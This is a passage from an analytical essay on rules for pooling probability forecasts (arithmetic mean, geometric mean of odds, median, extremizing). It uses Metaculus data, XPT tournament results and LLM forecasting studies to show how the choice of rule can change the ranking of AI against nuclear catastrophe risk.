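Sevilla picked the 1.55 because it gave about the best log score on these same questions, so its result benefits from hindsight. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor depends only on the number of forecasters and did practically as well, which is decent evidence that the gain is real. (The 0.340 does use hindsight, because 36% is the share of the questions that resolved "yes".)

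Extremizing also shrinks the gap between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds, from 0.022 to 0.005. This suggests that the arithmetic mean does worse on Metaculus mostly because its forecasts are too close to 50%, which a simple adjustment can fix. If so, these tests are only weak evidence that extremely low answers should have as much influence as the geometric mean of odds gives them.

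The theory is also limited because Neyman and Roughgarden derived their factor for averages of ordinary quantities, not log odds. Sevilla had the idea of applying it to log odds, and Neyman thought it would be better to choose the factor from data. The condition on the adversary can also fail, as in the example of the monster under one of three beds. There, the second expert to look is worth more than the first, because only the two reports together show where the monster is.

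For rare events, the starting point matters even more than the power. If two people start from a base rate of 1% and each finds separate evidence that doubles the odds, each will say about 2%, but someone with both pieces of evidence would say 3.9%. Squaring the pooled odds gives 0.04%, about a hundred times too low, because ordinary extremizing assumes that everybody started at 50%. Extremizing from 1% instead gives the right answer, but nobody knows what the starting point should be for an AI catastrophe.

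### Can extremizing change a ranking?

Raising the odds of every risk to the same power keeps the risks in the same order. The XPT's domain experts gave median forecasts of 12% for an AI catastrophe and 8% for a nuclear one. With a power of 1.5, these become 4.8% and 2.5%, so AI still ranks higher.

But using different powers for different risks can change the order. With a power of 1.5 for AI and 1.2 for nuclear war, the figures are 4.8% and 5.1%, so nuclear war ranks above AI. In this example, the order reverses whenever the power for AI is more than about 1.23 times the power for nuclear war.

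It may make sense to use different powers for the AI and nuclear forecasts. Neyman suspects that extremizing makes less sense when experts' forecasts vary less, because experts who agree probably have much the same information. If so, the widely spread AI forecasts should get a higher power than the nuclear ones, which would push AI's figure down further. But the AI forecasts might also be spread out because some of the forecasters are wrong, so it's hard to know how much weight to give this argument.

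Differences in panel size matter much less. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor would be about 1.69 for the XPT's 30 AI specialists and 1.65 for its 13 nuclear specialists. The AI factor is only 3% higher, far short of the 23% needed.

Different starting points can also reverse the order, even when the same power is used for both risks. With a power of 1.7, nuclear war would overtake AI if the analyst's starting odds for AI were more than three times those for nuclear war. An analyst who extremizes a ranking should therefore state the powers and starting points used.

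### Tests with language models

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models for probabilities on questions from the prediction site Manifold Markets. The models couldn't search the internet. Their training data may include the answers to older questions, so the main comparison used 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended.

The arithmetic mean had a Brier score of 0.313, the median had 0.343, and the geometric mean of odds did worse than both. The order was the same when Douven pooled ten larger models and five small ones separately. On Metaculus, the order was the reverse.

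All of these scores are worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The arithmetic mean was on the correct side of 50% for only 51% of the questions. When forecasters are confident but know very little, the rule that stays closest to 50% is likely to score best, and that is usually the arithmetic mean.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested whether two weaker models can together match a stronger one. They used 70 models' forecasts from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasting, and formed 1,121 pairs. Neither pooling rule was clearly better in this test. The arithmetic mean matched or beat the best single model in the comparison group for 70 pairs, and the geometric mean of odds did so for 52. But the geometric mean of odds came within 5% of the best model's Brier score for 375 pairs, compared with 345 for the arithmetic mean.

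Peng and colleagues also tried versions that learn a weight for each model from earlier data. The learned arithmetic mean succeeded for 315 pairs, and the learned log-odds average for only 84. This difference is weaker support for averaging probabilities than it looks, because the learned weights don't have to add up to one. In the nine comparison groups with the most shared questions, the best pairs' weights for averaging probabilities added up to between 0.66 and 0.79. With those weights, two forecasts of 50% would combine to give between 33% and 40%. The formula therefore lowers every forecast as well as averaging. The log-odds version can't do this, because low weights only move its forecasts towards 50%.

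In those same nine groups, the weights for log odds also added up to less than one. This is the opposite of extremizing, and it suggests that the models were overconfident. In the 16 groups of the main test, nine sums were above one and seven were below. So no standard power suits all forecasters. The arithmetic mean's good results with language models show what happens if the people with extreme views turn out to be overconfident, but they don't show that it would suit superforecasters.

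### What the resolved XPT questions add

The XPT included short-range questions partly to see whose views on long-range risks deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 to resolve. Median forecasts were more accurate than individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation. They may have been slightly more accurate than a forecast of no change, but they didn't beat extending current trends. The institute's summary gives no results for the other pooling rules, so this is evidence for pooling in general, not for the median in particular.

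On Metaculus, choosing whose forecasts to give more weight improved the score more than choosing the pooling rule did. In the XPT, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, and none of the correlations were statistically significant, so giving more weight to accurate forecasters wouldn't consistently favour high or low estimates of the risk from AI.

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%. Pooling these as two forecasts gives 5.5% with the arithmetic mean and 4.5% with the geometric mean of odds, so the arithmetic mean would have scored a little better. One question is not enough to show which rule is more accurate, but it does show that a low forecast from people with excellent records can be badly wrong.

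No pooling rule can do much about an error that most of the panel shares. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves geopolitical forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise and does little to reduce bias. If the whole panel underestimates the risk of an AI catastrophe, every rule will give too low a figure.

### Why the evidence runs out for rare events

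Simon_M's script reads each Metaculus question's forecasts on a scale from 1% to 99%. On such a scale, someone who believes that the chance is one in a million can't say anything lower than 1%. This hides most of the disagreement between the rules. Take the seven people from an earlier example, whose answers were 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on down to 0.00001%:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Ratio |
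|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 1.59% | 0.010% | 156 |
| Answers below 1% raised to 1% | 2.29% | 1.40% | 1.6 |

A test on the second row could never show whether the geometric mean of odds gives too low an estimate in the first row.

Allowing lower answers wouldn't help much by itself. If one rule gives an event a probability of 0.1%, another gives it 0.01%, and the event doesn't happen, their log scores are 0.0010 and 0.0001, and their Brier scores differ by about 0.000001. Adding ten such questions to the 847 from Metaculus would change the gap between the rules' average log scores by about 0.00001, far too little to show up in the table.

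If the event happens, the 0.01% forecast scores worse by 2.3, as much as it would gain over about 2,560 questions on which nothing happened. The result of a test with rare events therefore depends almost entirely on whether one or two of them occur.

It would take thousands of questions to tell the two forecasts apart with much confidence, and no tournament discussed here has had anything like that many about events this rare. Suppose one rule gave 0.1% to each of 1,000 independent questions, the other gave 0.01%, and none of the events happened. The chance of this would be 37% if 0.1% were right and 90% if 0.01% were right, so the results would favour the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1. With 3,000 questions and still no events, they would favour it by 15 to 1.

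Even such a test would have to use ordinary rare events, such as unusual election results or industrial accidents. Many of these have past cases to count, so a forecaster who gives a very low probability may have good evidence for it. It's less clear that someone who gives AI extinction a one-in-a-million chance has such evidence. Forecasts of extinction itself can only be scored if it doesn't happen, because nobody would be left to score them if it did.

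## Formal properties of the rules

Because resolved questions provide little evidence about rare events, people also compare pooling rules by their consistency. Ideally, a pooled probability wouldn't depend on whether forecasters hear news before or after their answers are pooled, how finely a question divides the possible outcomes, or whether the question covers a year or a century. None of the three rules passes all these tests, and failing the second or third can change which risk ranks first.

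### Pooling before or after an update

Suppose Maya gives an event a 50% chance and Tom gives it 10%. Both then learn something that is nine times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. This multiplies each person's odds by nine, so Maya moves to 90% and Tom to 50%. Someone who wants a pooled figure can pool the new forecasts, or pool the old ones and then multiply the pooled odds by nine:

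| | Old forecasts pooled | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Arithmetic mean | 30% | 79.4% | 70% |

If forecasters agree on how strong a piece of new evidence is, the geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether they update on it before or after their forecasts are pooled. The update adds the same amount to each forecaster's log odds, so it adds that amount to the average too. With the arithmetic mean of probabilities, the result generally depends on the order.

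Statisticians call a rule externally Bayesian if updating each forecast on the same evidence and then pooling always gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. The term comes from *Externally Bayesian Groups* (Madansky, 1964), which proposed as an axiom that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proved that the logarithmic pool is the only formula with this property under certain regularity conditions. Its weights can favour some forecasters over others, but they must be fixed and add up to one.

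For a single yes-or-no question, the median of an odd-sized group also passes the test, because the update keeps the forecasters in the same order, so the same person stays in the middle. Genest's theorem is about combining whole distributions, so it doesn't contradict this. With three or more outcomes, the medians often don't add up to 100%.

The property is useful for updating old forecasts. Suppose an analyst thinks that AI progress since 2022 should double everybody's odds of an AI catastrophe. If the XPT forecasts were pooled with the geometric mean of odds, the analyst can double the pooled odds, but updating an arithmetic mean requires the individual forecasts.

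With the arithmetic mean, the effect of updating before or after pooling depends on the size of the probabilities. If two people say 0.1% and 1%, and new evidence doubles their odds, the result is about 1.09% in either order. If they say 0.1% and 90%, and the evidence multiplies their odds by ten, updating first gives 49.9% and pooling first gives 89.1%. The discrepancy is therefore minor for most risks but can be serious for AI, where some forecasts give very high probabilities.

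### Whether the weights should change

Alex Mennen, who defends the arithmetic mean in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, considers external Bayesianity a flaw in any rule that weights all experts equally. In a discussion with Sevilla, Mennen argued that new evidence should also change how much we trust each expert, because some will have expected it more than others.

Suppose the news that Maya and Tom heard had a 90% chance of appearing if the event was coming and a 10% chance otherwise. Maya, who started at 50%, would have expected to hear it with probability 50%. Tom, who started at 10%, would have expected it with probability 18%. If they began with equal weights, and we think one of them has the right model but don't know which, their weights should now be in the ratio 50 to 18, or about 74% and 26%. The weighted arithmetic mean of their new forecasts is

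0.735 × 90% + 0.265 × 50% = 79.4%

This is the same result as pooling first. With weights that change in this way, the arithmetic mean is externally Bayesian, but the geometric mean of odds is not. The new weights would raise the geometric result from 75% to 83%.

Sevilla agreed that evidence about the experts should change their weights, but replied that just pooling their forecasts doesn't give us any. Mennen answered that the news itself is the evidence, since the experts gave it different probabilities.

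Mennen is right in principle, but the adjustment is hard to trust in practice. The XPT's domain experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. If the two groups had started with equal weights, AI's success on this one question would shift the weights to 79% for the experts and 21% for the superforecasters. Such a large shift makes sense only if the group with the better model of mathematics competitions also has the better model of catastrophes.

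### Adding outcomes before or after pooling

A forecaster who assigns 3% to AI extinction and 1% to nuclear extinction assigns 4% to extinction by one or the other. A pooling rule satisfies marginalisation if adding the probabilities of outcomes and then pooling gives the same result as pooling and then adding. The arithmetic mean satisfies this because the average of the sums equals the sum of the averages.

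Mennen's post shows how the geometric mean of odds fails. Exactly one of A, B and C will happen. The first expert gives A 50% and the others 25% each, the second favours B in the same way, and the third favours C. Each outcome gets one forecast of 50% and two of 25%, so the geometric mean of odds is 32.5% for each, and the three add up to only 97.5%. The arithmetic mean gives a third to each. (The median gives 25% to each, which is worse.)

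The three results can be scaled up until they add to 100%, which is what the logarithmic pool does when it handles several outcomes at once. Mennen objects that the probability of A then depends on which other outcomes the experts forecast. It is 32.5% if they forecast only A and 33.3% if they also forecast B and C, although nobody has learned anything new about A.

Less than a percentage point is at stake there, but the same problem can reverse a ranking. Suppose two people forecast which catastrophe will happen this century, and they treat AI and nuclear war as exclusive outcomes:

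| | AI | Nuclear war | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.02% | 2% | 97.98% |
| Second person | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 47.5% | 2% | 50.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds, one outcome at a time | 5.8% | 2% | 55.1% |
| Logarithmic pool of all three outcomes | 6.7% | 9.7% | 83.5% |

AI catastrophe is almost three times as likely as nuclear war when the outcomes are pooled one at a time, but less likely when they are pooled together. For each outcome, the last row gives the square root of the product of the two people's probabilities, rescaled so that the results add up to 100%.

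The joint pool's probability of nuclear war is 9.7%, although both people gave it 2%, because the second person leaves only 5% for everything other than an AI catastrophe and gives two-fifths of that to nuclear war. The pool depends on how likely each person thinks nuclear war is relative to an AI catastrophe and to "neither", and the two people differ greatly on both. Someone who trusted the first person about AI, and the second about what happens without an AI catastrophe, would put nuclear war at about 40%.

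The statistician Dennis Lindley gave roughly this defence in 1983. He argued that marginalisation is a flawed requirement because adding outcomes together before pooling throws away information. In the example of the monster under one of three beds, the logarithmic pool reached 94.6% only because it used the experts' full reports. If they had reported only on the third bed, any average would have been 49.98%. The arithmetic mean gives 49.98% either way, because its figure for each outcome depends only on the forecasts for that outcome. Neyman calls this property eventwise independence and notes that it isn't always desirable.

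Sevilla points out in *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* that people can agree completely about the evidence for each of three outcomes and still disagree about whether it favours the first outcome over the other two combined. In a reader's example, a coin is fair, always lands heads or always lands tails. Two people each give "fair" a 50% probability, but one puts the rest on "always heads" and the other on "always tails". When the coin lands heads, the first person's probability for "fair" falls to 33% and the second's rises to 100%. Sevilla had at first counted Mennen's three-outcome example against the geometric mean of odds, but concluded from cases like this that merging outcomes isn't natural in Bayesian reasoning.

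Mennen replied that the trouble in the three-outcome example comes from the experts having different beliefs about what happens if A doesn't, and Sevilla agreed. That leaves open whether a pooled forecast of A should take those beliefs into account. For a catastrophe ranking, it probably shouldn't. The second person's split of the last 5% may reflect real knowledge about nuclear war, but someone who is 95% sure of an AI catastrophe may not have thought much about how to divide the rest.

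McConway (1981) proved in *Marginalization and Linear Opinion Pools* that with three or more outcomes, only a weighted arithmetic mean satisfies marginalisation. Together with Genest's theorem, this means that a rule with fixed weights can have both properties only if it gives one person all the weight.

Dietrich and List (2013), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, question the assumption behind the classic results that a group that cares about two events must also care about the event that at least one of them happens. Their example is a group that wants the probability of rain and of an interest-rate increase, but has no use for the probability of "rain or an interest-rate increase". Similarly, ranking risks doesn't require their combined probability, although calculating AI's share of total risk does. Under the geometric mean of odds, AI's 40% of the XPT's total extinction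 risk isn't strictly a share, because the pooled probabilities of the separate risks needn't add up to the pooled total.

Joint pooling wouldn't reverse the XPT's extinction ranking. The effect is large only when many people give one outcome a very high probability, and 95% of the AI answers were at or below 37%. Based on the percentiles, joint pooling would reduce AI's lead over nuclear weapons from about sixfold to no less than about fivefold. AI and nuclear war could each cause a catastrophe short of extinction in the same century, so the calculation for those catastrophes would have required participants to forecast "both" as a separate outcome.

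### A year or a century

A constant annual risk r, independent from year to year, adds up to 1 − (1 − r)^100 over a century. An analyst can pool annual risks and convert the result, or convert each person's risk and then pool. Rodriguez's four estimates of nuclear war show the difference:

| Risk over 100 years | Pool annual risks, then convert | Convert, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 67% | 58% |
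| Geometric mean of odds | 57% | 61% |

The arithmetic mean is higher than the geometric mean of odds in the first column and lower in the second. Some of the century figures are well above 50%, where the geometric mean of odds tends to be higher.

Converting annual estimates to century risks before pooling them generally lowers the result under the arithmetic mean. Going from 1% to 2% per year adds less to the century risk than going from zero to 1%, so a high annual estimate has less influence. Under the geometric mean of odds, converting first raises the result, because a high annual risk becomes a century risk with very high odds.

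The difference can change a ranking under either rule. Suppose two people put the annual risk from AI at 0.01% and 2%, which correspond to 1% and 87% over a century:

| AI risk | Pooled annual risk | Converted to a century | Pooled century risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.005% | 63.6% | 43.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.143% | 13.3% | 20.4% |

If both people agree that the risk of nuclear war is 0.2% per year, or 18% per century, the geometric mean of odds ranks nuclear war first by annual risk and AI first by century risk. If they instead agree on 0.8% per year, or 55% per century, the arithmetic mean ranks AI first by annual risk and nuclear war first by century risk.

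With an odd number of people, the median gives the same ranking either way, because conversion never changes the order of the answers and the same person stays in the middle. With an even number, the median is halfway between the two middle answers, so conversion can change the ranking, as it can with the means.

Mennen's idea that one forecaster has the right model suggests converting annual risks to century risks before taking their arithmetic mean. If the AI risk is either 0.01% or 2% per year, with equal probability, the chance of a catastrophe in the first year is 1.005%. Each year without one is evidence for the lower figure, so after a hundred such years the chance for the next year is only about 0.25%. Converting the first year's 1.005% to a century does not account for this, and the right answer is 43.9%, the mean of the two century risks. The same reasoning favours 58% over 67%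 for Rodriguez's estimates, if one of the four is correct.

Grilo converted the XPT's extinction forecasts to annual risks before pooling them, but his ranking doesn't depend on that choice. His arithmetic means correspond to a risk by 2100 of at least about 3% for AI and at most 1.6% for nuclear weapons. Under the geometric mean of odds, pooling century risks instead would raise AI's relative risk, because AI has more of the high forecasts.

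### How a scoring rule leads to a pooling rule

The Brier score and the log score each lead to a particular pooling rule. Someone who knows only the forecasts from the earlier example, Maya's 50% and Tom's 10%, could copy one of them at random. Their average Brier score would be 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't.

A single forecast x can do better in both cases. Raising x improves the score if the event happens and worsens it if it doesn't, so the largest guaranteed improvement comes where the two improvements are equal:

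0.53 − (1 − x)² = 0.13 − x²

The squared terms cancel and leave x = 0.30, the arithmetic mean. It scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, 0.04 better than the random pick in either case.

Under the log score, the random pick averages 1.498 if the event happens and 0.399 if it doesn't. Setting the improvements equal gives

1.498 + ln x = 0.399 + ln(1 − x)

so the log odds of x are −1.099. The odds are 1 to 3, and x is 25%, the geometric mean of odds. The improvement is about 0.11 in either case.

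*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* describes an earlier proof by Neyman and Roughgarden that every proper score has its own pooling rule of this kind, and that every rule satisfying certain natural axioms comes from some proper score. No proper score gives the median, because changing any one forecast changes the result of these rules but often leaves the median the same.

This link doesn't determine which rule will score best on real questions. On Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean even on the Brier score. The guarantee only compares the pool with copying a random forecaster, who may be badly wrong. Neyman's advice is that any reason to prefer one score is also a reason to prefer the matching rule. Someone who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.01% therefore has a reason to use the log score and the geometric mean of odds, while someone who treats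 both as practically zero may as well use the Brier score and the arithmetic mean.

The geometric mean of odds also makes more sense than the arithmetic mean if the forecasters are well calibrated. Neyman and Roughgarden give the example of one expert who forecasts 0.1% and another who forecasts 50%. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 3%, and the arithmetic mean gives about 25%. If the first expert is well calibrated, a forecast of 0.1% implies strong evidence, while the second expert may have forecast 50% only for lack of evidence.

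The logarithmic pool can perform extremely badly when forecasters are not calibrated. If one person says one in a billion and another says 50%, it gives about one in 32,000. If the event then happens, the log score penalty is 10.4, compared with 1.4 for the arithmetic mean, and this gap grows without limit as the lower forecast approaches zero. When Neyman and Roughgarden designed a method for learning the experts' weights over time, they had to assume calibration because no guarantee was possible without it. They could relax this slightly, to the assumption that no expert understates the chance of any outcome by more than a constant factor. Nobody can check whether the people who give AI extinction a one in a billion chance meet even this weaker condition.

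### Why averages waste information

All three rules have a different problem when forecasters are calibrated. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) gives the example of two doctors who each put the chance that a patient is healthy at 90%, one from an MRI scan and the other from a blood test. As in the case for extremizing, their combined evidence supports a higher figure, but any average of their forecasts is still 90%.

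Satopää proves that this is a general problem. A pooling rule is efficient if it gives the probability that somebody should hold after learning all the forecasts and knowing how they relate to each other. The theorem says that a rule can't be efficient if:

- every forecaster is calibrated
- each forecaster's information is finite
- at least two forecasters sometimes disagree
- whenever they disagree, the pooled figure is strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts.

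To see why, suppose 90% is the highest forecast either doctor ever gives. Of the patients to whom the first doctor gives 90%, 90% are healthy. The second doctor gives some of these patients less than 90%, so the average of their two forecasts is also less than 90%. The others get 90% from both doctors, so their average is 90%. Across the whole group, the pooled forecasts therefore average less than 90%, which is too low because 90% of the group are healthy.

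The last condition is important. Suppose one person knows only whether a die landed on 1, another knows only whether it landed on 6, and both forecast whether the number is even. If it landed on 6, the first person says 60% and the second says 100%. The right pooled answer is 100%, equal to the highest forecast, so the theorem doesn't apply. The geometric mean of odds gives the right answer here because a forecast of 0% or 100% overrides the rest. That is also why zeros cause so much trouble in the XPT.

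Satopää shows that the arithmetic mean is too close to the base rate. It gives the right weight to information that everybody has and too little to information that only some people have. It therefore works well when people share most of their information. For example, in 1906, 787 visitors to a country fair looked at the same ox and guessed its weight, and their average was within a pound of the true 1,198 pounds.

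These results don't favour any of the three rules over the others. They also don't show how far to move a pooled AI forecast or in which direction, because that depends on an unknown base rate. Satopää extends the analysis to forecasters who make random errors centred on zero and finds a similar inefficiency in large groups.

### Pooling forecasts or pooling models

Logarithmic pooling can lose some of the evidence behind people's opinions. In *Geometric Pooling*, the philosophers Pettigrew and Weisberg recently considered two people who start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Each tosses the coin 100 times, and one gets 70 heads while the other gets 30. The logarithmic pool of their resulting probabilities for each possible bias is what one person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. The pool has the right proportion of heads but reflects only half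 of the evidence, since together they saw 200 tosses. With 50 people, it would reflect only a fiftieth.

Multiplying the probabilities without taking a root would keep all the evidence, but if people pool more than once, it counts the earlier evidence again each time. In one of Pettigrew and Weisberg's examples, two people who have seen one head in four tosses between them pool twice and end up with the beliefs of someone who has seen two heads in six.

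When people pool forecasts of the next toss instead, the arithmetic mean does well. Here is the same idea with a rarer event. Two engineers each watch 100 launches of the same kind of rocket. One sees ten failures and the other sees none. Starting from the same assumption that every failure rate is equally likely, they give the next launch a 10.8% and a 0.98% chance of failing:

| | Chance that the next launch fails |
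|---|---|
| Someone who saw all 200 launches | 5.4% |
| Arithmetic mean of the two forecasts | 5.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the two forecasts | 3.3% |
| Logarithmic pool of their beliefs about the failure rate | 5.9% |

When two people have seen equally many cases, the arithmetic mean of their forecasts exactly equals the forecast implied by the logarithmic pool of their underlying beliefs. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove this for a wide range of starting beliefs. An argument for pooling people's beliefs logarithmically can therefore also be an argument for taking the arithmetic mean of their forecasts.

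The argument applies when forecasters disagree because they have seen different samples of the same process. Some of the disagreement about nuclear war may arise this way, since forecasters draw on different near misses and crises. Disagreement about AI extinction mostly doesn't, because there are no past cases. Applying the argument to nuclear war but not to AI extinction would mean ranking the two risks with different pooling rules.

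Baccelli and Stewart showed in 2023 that the logarithmic pool can recover all the combined evidence if people share their probabilities for every possible sequence of tosses. Pettigrew and Weisberg reply that other rules can do this too, and that people could more easily just say what they saw. They call the method "a mixed bag". Elkin and Pettigrew survey the wider field in *Opinion Pooling* (2024) and conclude that no single strategy works for every occasion.

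One alternative in their survey is to report a range. If one person says 20% and another says 40%, the group's opinion is "between 20% and 40%". This avoids having to choose an average, but often doesn't produce a ranking. For the two people who gave AI 0.02% and 95%, the range extends far above and far below the 2% for nuclear war.

*Occam's Razor in Pooling of Probability Densities* (Kárný, 2026) combines the geometric and arithmetic means. The method divides the possible values of an unknown quantity into regions, pools the forecasts geometrically within each region, and adds the regions with weights, as an arithmetic mean would. Kárný derives it from the principle of minimum relative entropy, which roughly means changing a starting distribution as little as the new information allows. With only one region, the method is ordinary logarithmic pooling.

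The hybrid is meant for quantities with many possible values, such as sensor readings. A question about whether AI will cause a catastrophe has only two answers, so there is little to divide into regions. The hybrid would be better suited to forecasts of the death toll of an AI catastrophe, but somebody would still have to choose the regions. Kárný says this choice can be optimised, though doing so is hard. The paper includes no simulations, on the grounds that a deductive result doesn't need them to verify it, so it offers no evidence that the hybrid forecasts more accurately than either mean.

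## Choosing a rule under deep disagreement

Each pooling rule is right under certain assumptions about the forecasters, so choosing one means judging which assumptions fit the people who forecast AI and nuclear risk. For catastrophes, this can decide the ranking. Suppose we treat the XPT's superforecasters as one forecaster and its domain experts as another, and pool their medians for 2100:

| Catastrophe by 2100 | AI | Nuclear weapons |
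|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 4% |
| Domain experts | 12% | 8% |
| Arithmetic mean | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.2% | 5.7% |

AI ranks first by the arithmetic mean (which is also the median when there are only two forecasts) and second by the geometric mean of odds. The comparison is rough because the AI experts and the nuclear experts were different people and each input is already a median.

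The ranking also depends on how much weight the experts get. AI ranks first if they get more than 32% under the arithmetic mean, or more than 59% under the geometric mean of odds. Anyone who gives them a weight between those two figures has to choose a rule before ranking the risks.

### If one forecaster has the right model

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who generally prefers the geometric mean of odds, pointed out an exception in a discussion with Sevilla. If exactly one of the estimates is correct and we don't know which, the arithmetic mean is exactly right. The philosopher Toby Ord often reasons this way, and it is one of Mennen's main arguments in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. It has three steps:

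1. One forecaster's probability reflects all the available information, and the others have nothing to add.
2. We can't tell who that is, even after seeing the forecasts, so everyone has the same chance of being right.
3. The probability of the event is therefore the sum, over all forecasters, of each one's chance of being right times the probability that person gives.

With n forecasters, each chance is 1/n and the sum is the arithmetic mean. In the table, this reasoning puts AI first.

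The third step is ordinary probability theory, so a critic has to reject one of the other two. The second is open to question because an extreme forecast may be a sign that the forecaster has seen more evidence. A reader of Mennen's post simulated experts who each look once, at a random time, at a probability that starts at 50% and drifts as evidence arrives. The expert who looks last knows the most, and although we don't know who that is, later observers tend to give more extreme forecasts. In this simulation, the geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean under a wide range of settings.

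Mennen gives an example that points the other way. Two experts forecast the next 20 tosses of a coin. The first thinks every sequence is equally likely, so each has a chance of about one in a million. The second gives one particular sequence a 10% chance, and so is the one claiming to know something remarkable.

So which forecast is extreme depends on the starting point, and people who forecast AI risk don't share one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the follow-up project with 22 people. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. A sceptic would therefore want special evidence for a forecast of 20%, and a concerned participant would want it for a forecast of 0.1%. Someone with no view about the starting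 point can't treat either number as a sign of better information, so the second step is fairly sound for AI.

XPT participants also predicted each other's answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that those who did this best gave lower estimates for every source of risk. The fifth of superforecasters who were best at it put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. If this skill carries over to forecasting AI, the sceptics deserve more than equal weight. Nobody can check that yet, and accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with views on long-range risk.

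### Does the highest number always win?

Critics often complain that the arithmetic mean lets whoever gives the highest number decide the ranking. One of Mennen's readers gave the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which makes a ticket seem well worth buying. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million.

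Another reader applied the same numbers to a different question, whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within 12 months. Nine people notice how long the sequence is and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes covid, and says one in ten. In this case the arithmetic mean is too low by a factor of ten, and the geometric mean of odds by a factor of about two million.

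The lottery is a bad test of the one-model argument. We know the tenth person is wrong because we know how lotteries work, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about AI extinction.

In a large panel, one person also has limited influence on the arithmetic mean. In the data from *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, the highest answer accounts for 17% of the mean for AI. Without it, the mean for AI would still be nearly five times the mean for nuclear weapons. The complaint is fair for a panel of five, and for a larger panel in which a whole faction gives very high answers.

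### If each forecast already allows for the others

Sevilla's case for the geometric mean of odds instead assumes that each forecaster has some evidence and has already adjusted for how the others might be right, giving an all-things-considered forecast. If everyone has done this, no single person has the right model. Each forecast summarises real evidence, and evidence adds up in log odds, so it makes sense to average the forecasts on that scale. A very low forecast should then count heavily, because a careful person wouldn't give it without very strong evidence.

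Applied to the table's figures, this reasoning ranks nuclear weapons first. The superforecasters' odds for a nuclear catastrophe are 1.9 times their odds for an AI catastrophe, while the experts' odds for an AI catastrophe are only 1.6 times their odds for a nuclear one.

Borrowing an old distinction, Sevilla said that the arithmetic mean is for hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and the geometric mean is for foxes, who know many things. He admitted that his preference for foxes rested on intuition, and said the discussion had made him less confident of it.

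Many forecasts don't fit the fox description. Ord noted that scientists often build a model, calculate a probability of 10⁻¹², and report it as their own. Grilo's estimate of the risk of nuclear extinction, six in a trillion per year, comes from a model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model misses something important, and that the risk would then be 0.01% per year. This possibility alone contributes one in a million per year, over 100,000 times the model's figure.

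The XPT results suggest that participants did not fully allow for each other's views. If they had, their forecasts should have moved closer together during the tournament, but *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports minimal convergence. In the later journal article, Karger and colleagues find this less puzzling if people were mainly looking for evidence that confirmed their beliefs. The strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

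Sevilla later drew up a flowchart that keeps the geometric mean of odds as the default but has several exceptions:

- If the estimates come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, use the arithmetic mean. For example, one estimate might assume that advanced AI will come from today's methods, and another that it will come from copying human brains.
- If there are badly calibrated outliers, remove them and use the geometric mean of odds. If that isn't possible, use a rule that resists outliers, such as the median.
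- If the group has a record of underconfidence, consider extremizing.
- If the group tends to overestimate the chance of "yes", correct for that. Sevilla first suggested the geometric mean of the probabilities, but withdrew this when it stopped winning on newer Metaculus data.

A reader asked how to tell the first case from the default, since a person's judgement is also a kind of model. Sevilla tentatively answered that the geometric mean suits forecasters who draw on different sources of information. In another exchange, extinction estimates spanned many orders of magnitude because they came from fitting different distributions to the same data. Sevilla recommended the arithmetic mean, arguing that the possibility of a fat tail dominates the uncertainty. The reader preferred to stay with the median.

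By these standards, the default rule is poorly suited to forecasts of AI extinction, because the forecasts span many orders of magnitude, some of the outliers are hard to believe, and the two camps seem to be using different models.

### If some answers are careless or strategic

The case for the median assumes only that some answers are careless or dishonest, that we can't pick them out, and that they make up less than half of the panel. The median then can't fall outside the range of the remaining answers. XPT participants later recalled people who gave an event a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050, and one who estimated that fewer than 100 humans would ever live in the future.

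Suppose 88 people all put a risk at 2%, and then one of them changes their answer to influence the result:

| New answer | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.10% | 2% | 2.20% |
| One in a billion | 1.98% | 2% | 1.66% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 1.98% | 2% | 0.96% |

One forecaster can't move the arithmetic mean by much more than a percentage point, but can push the geometric mean of odds arbitrarily close to zero.

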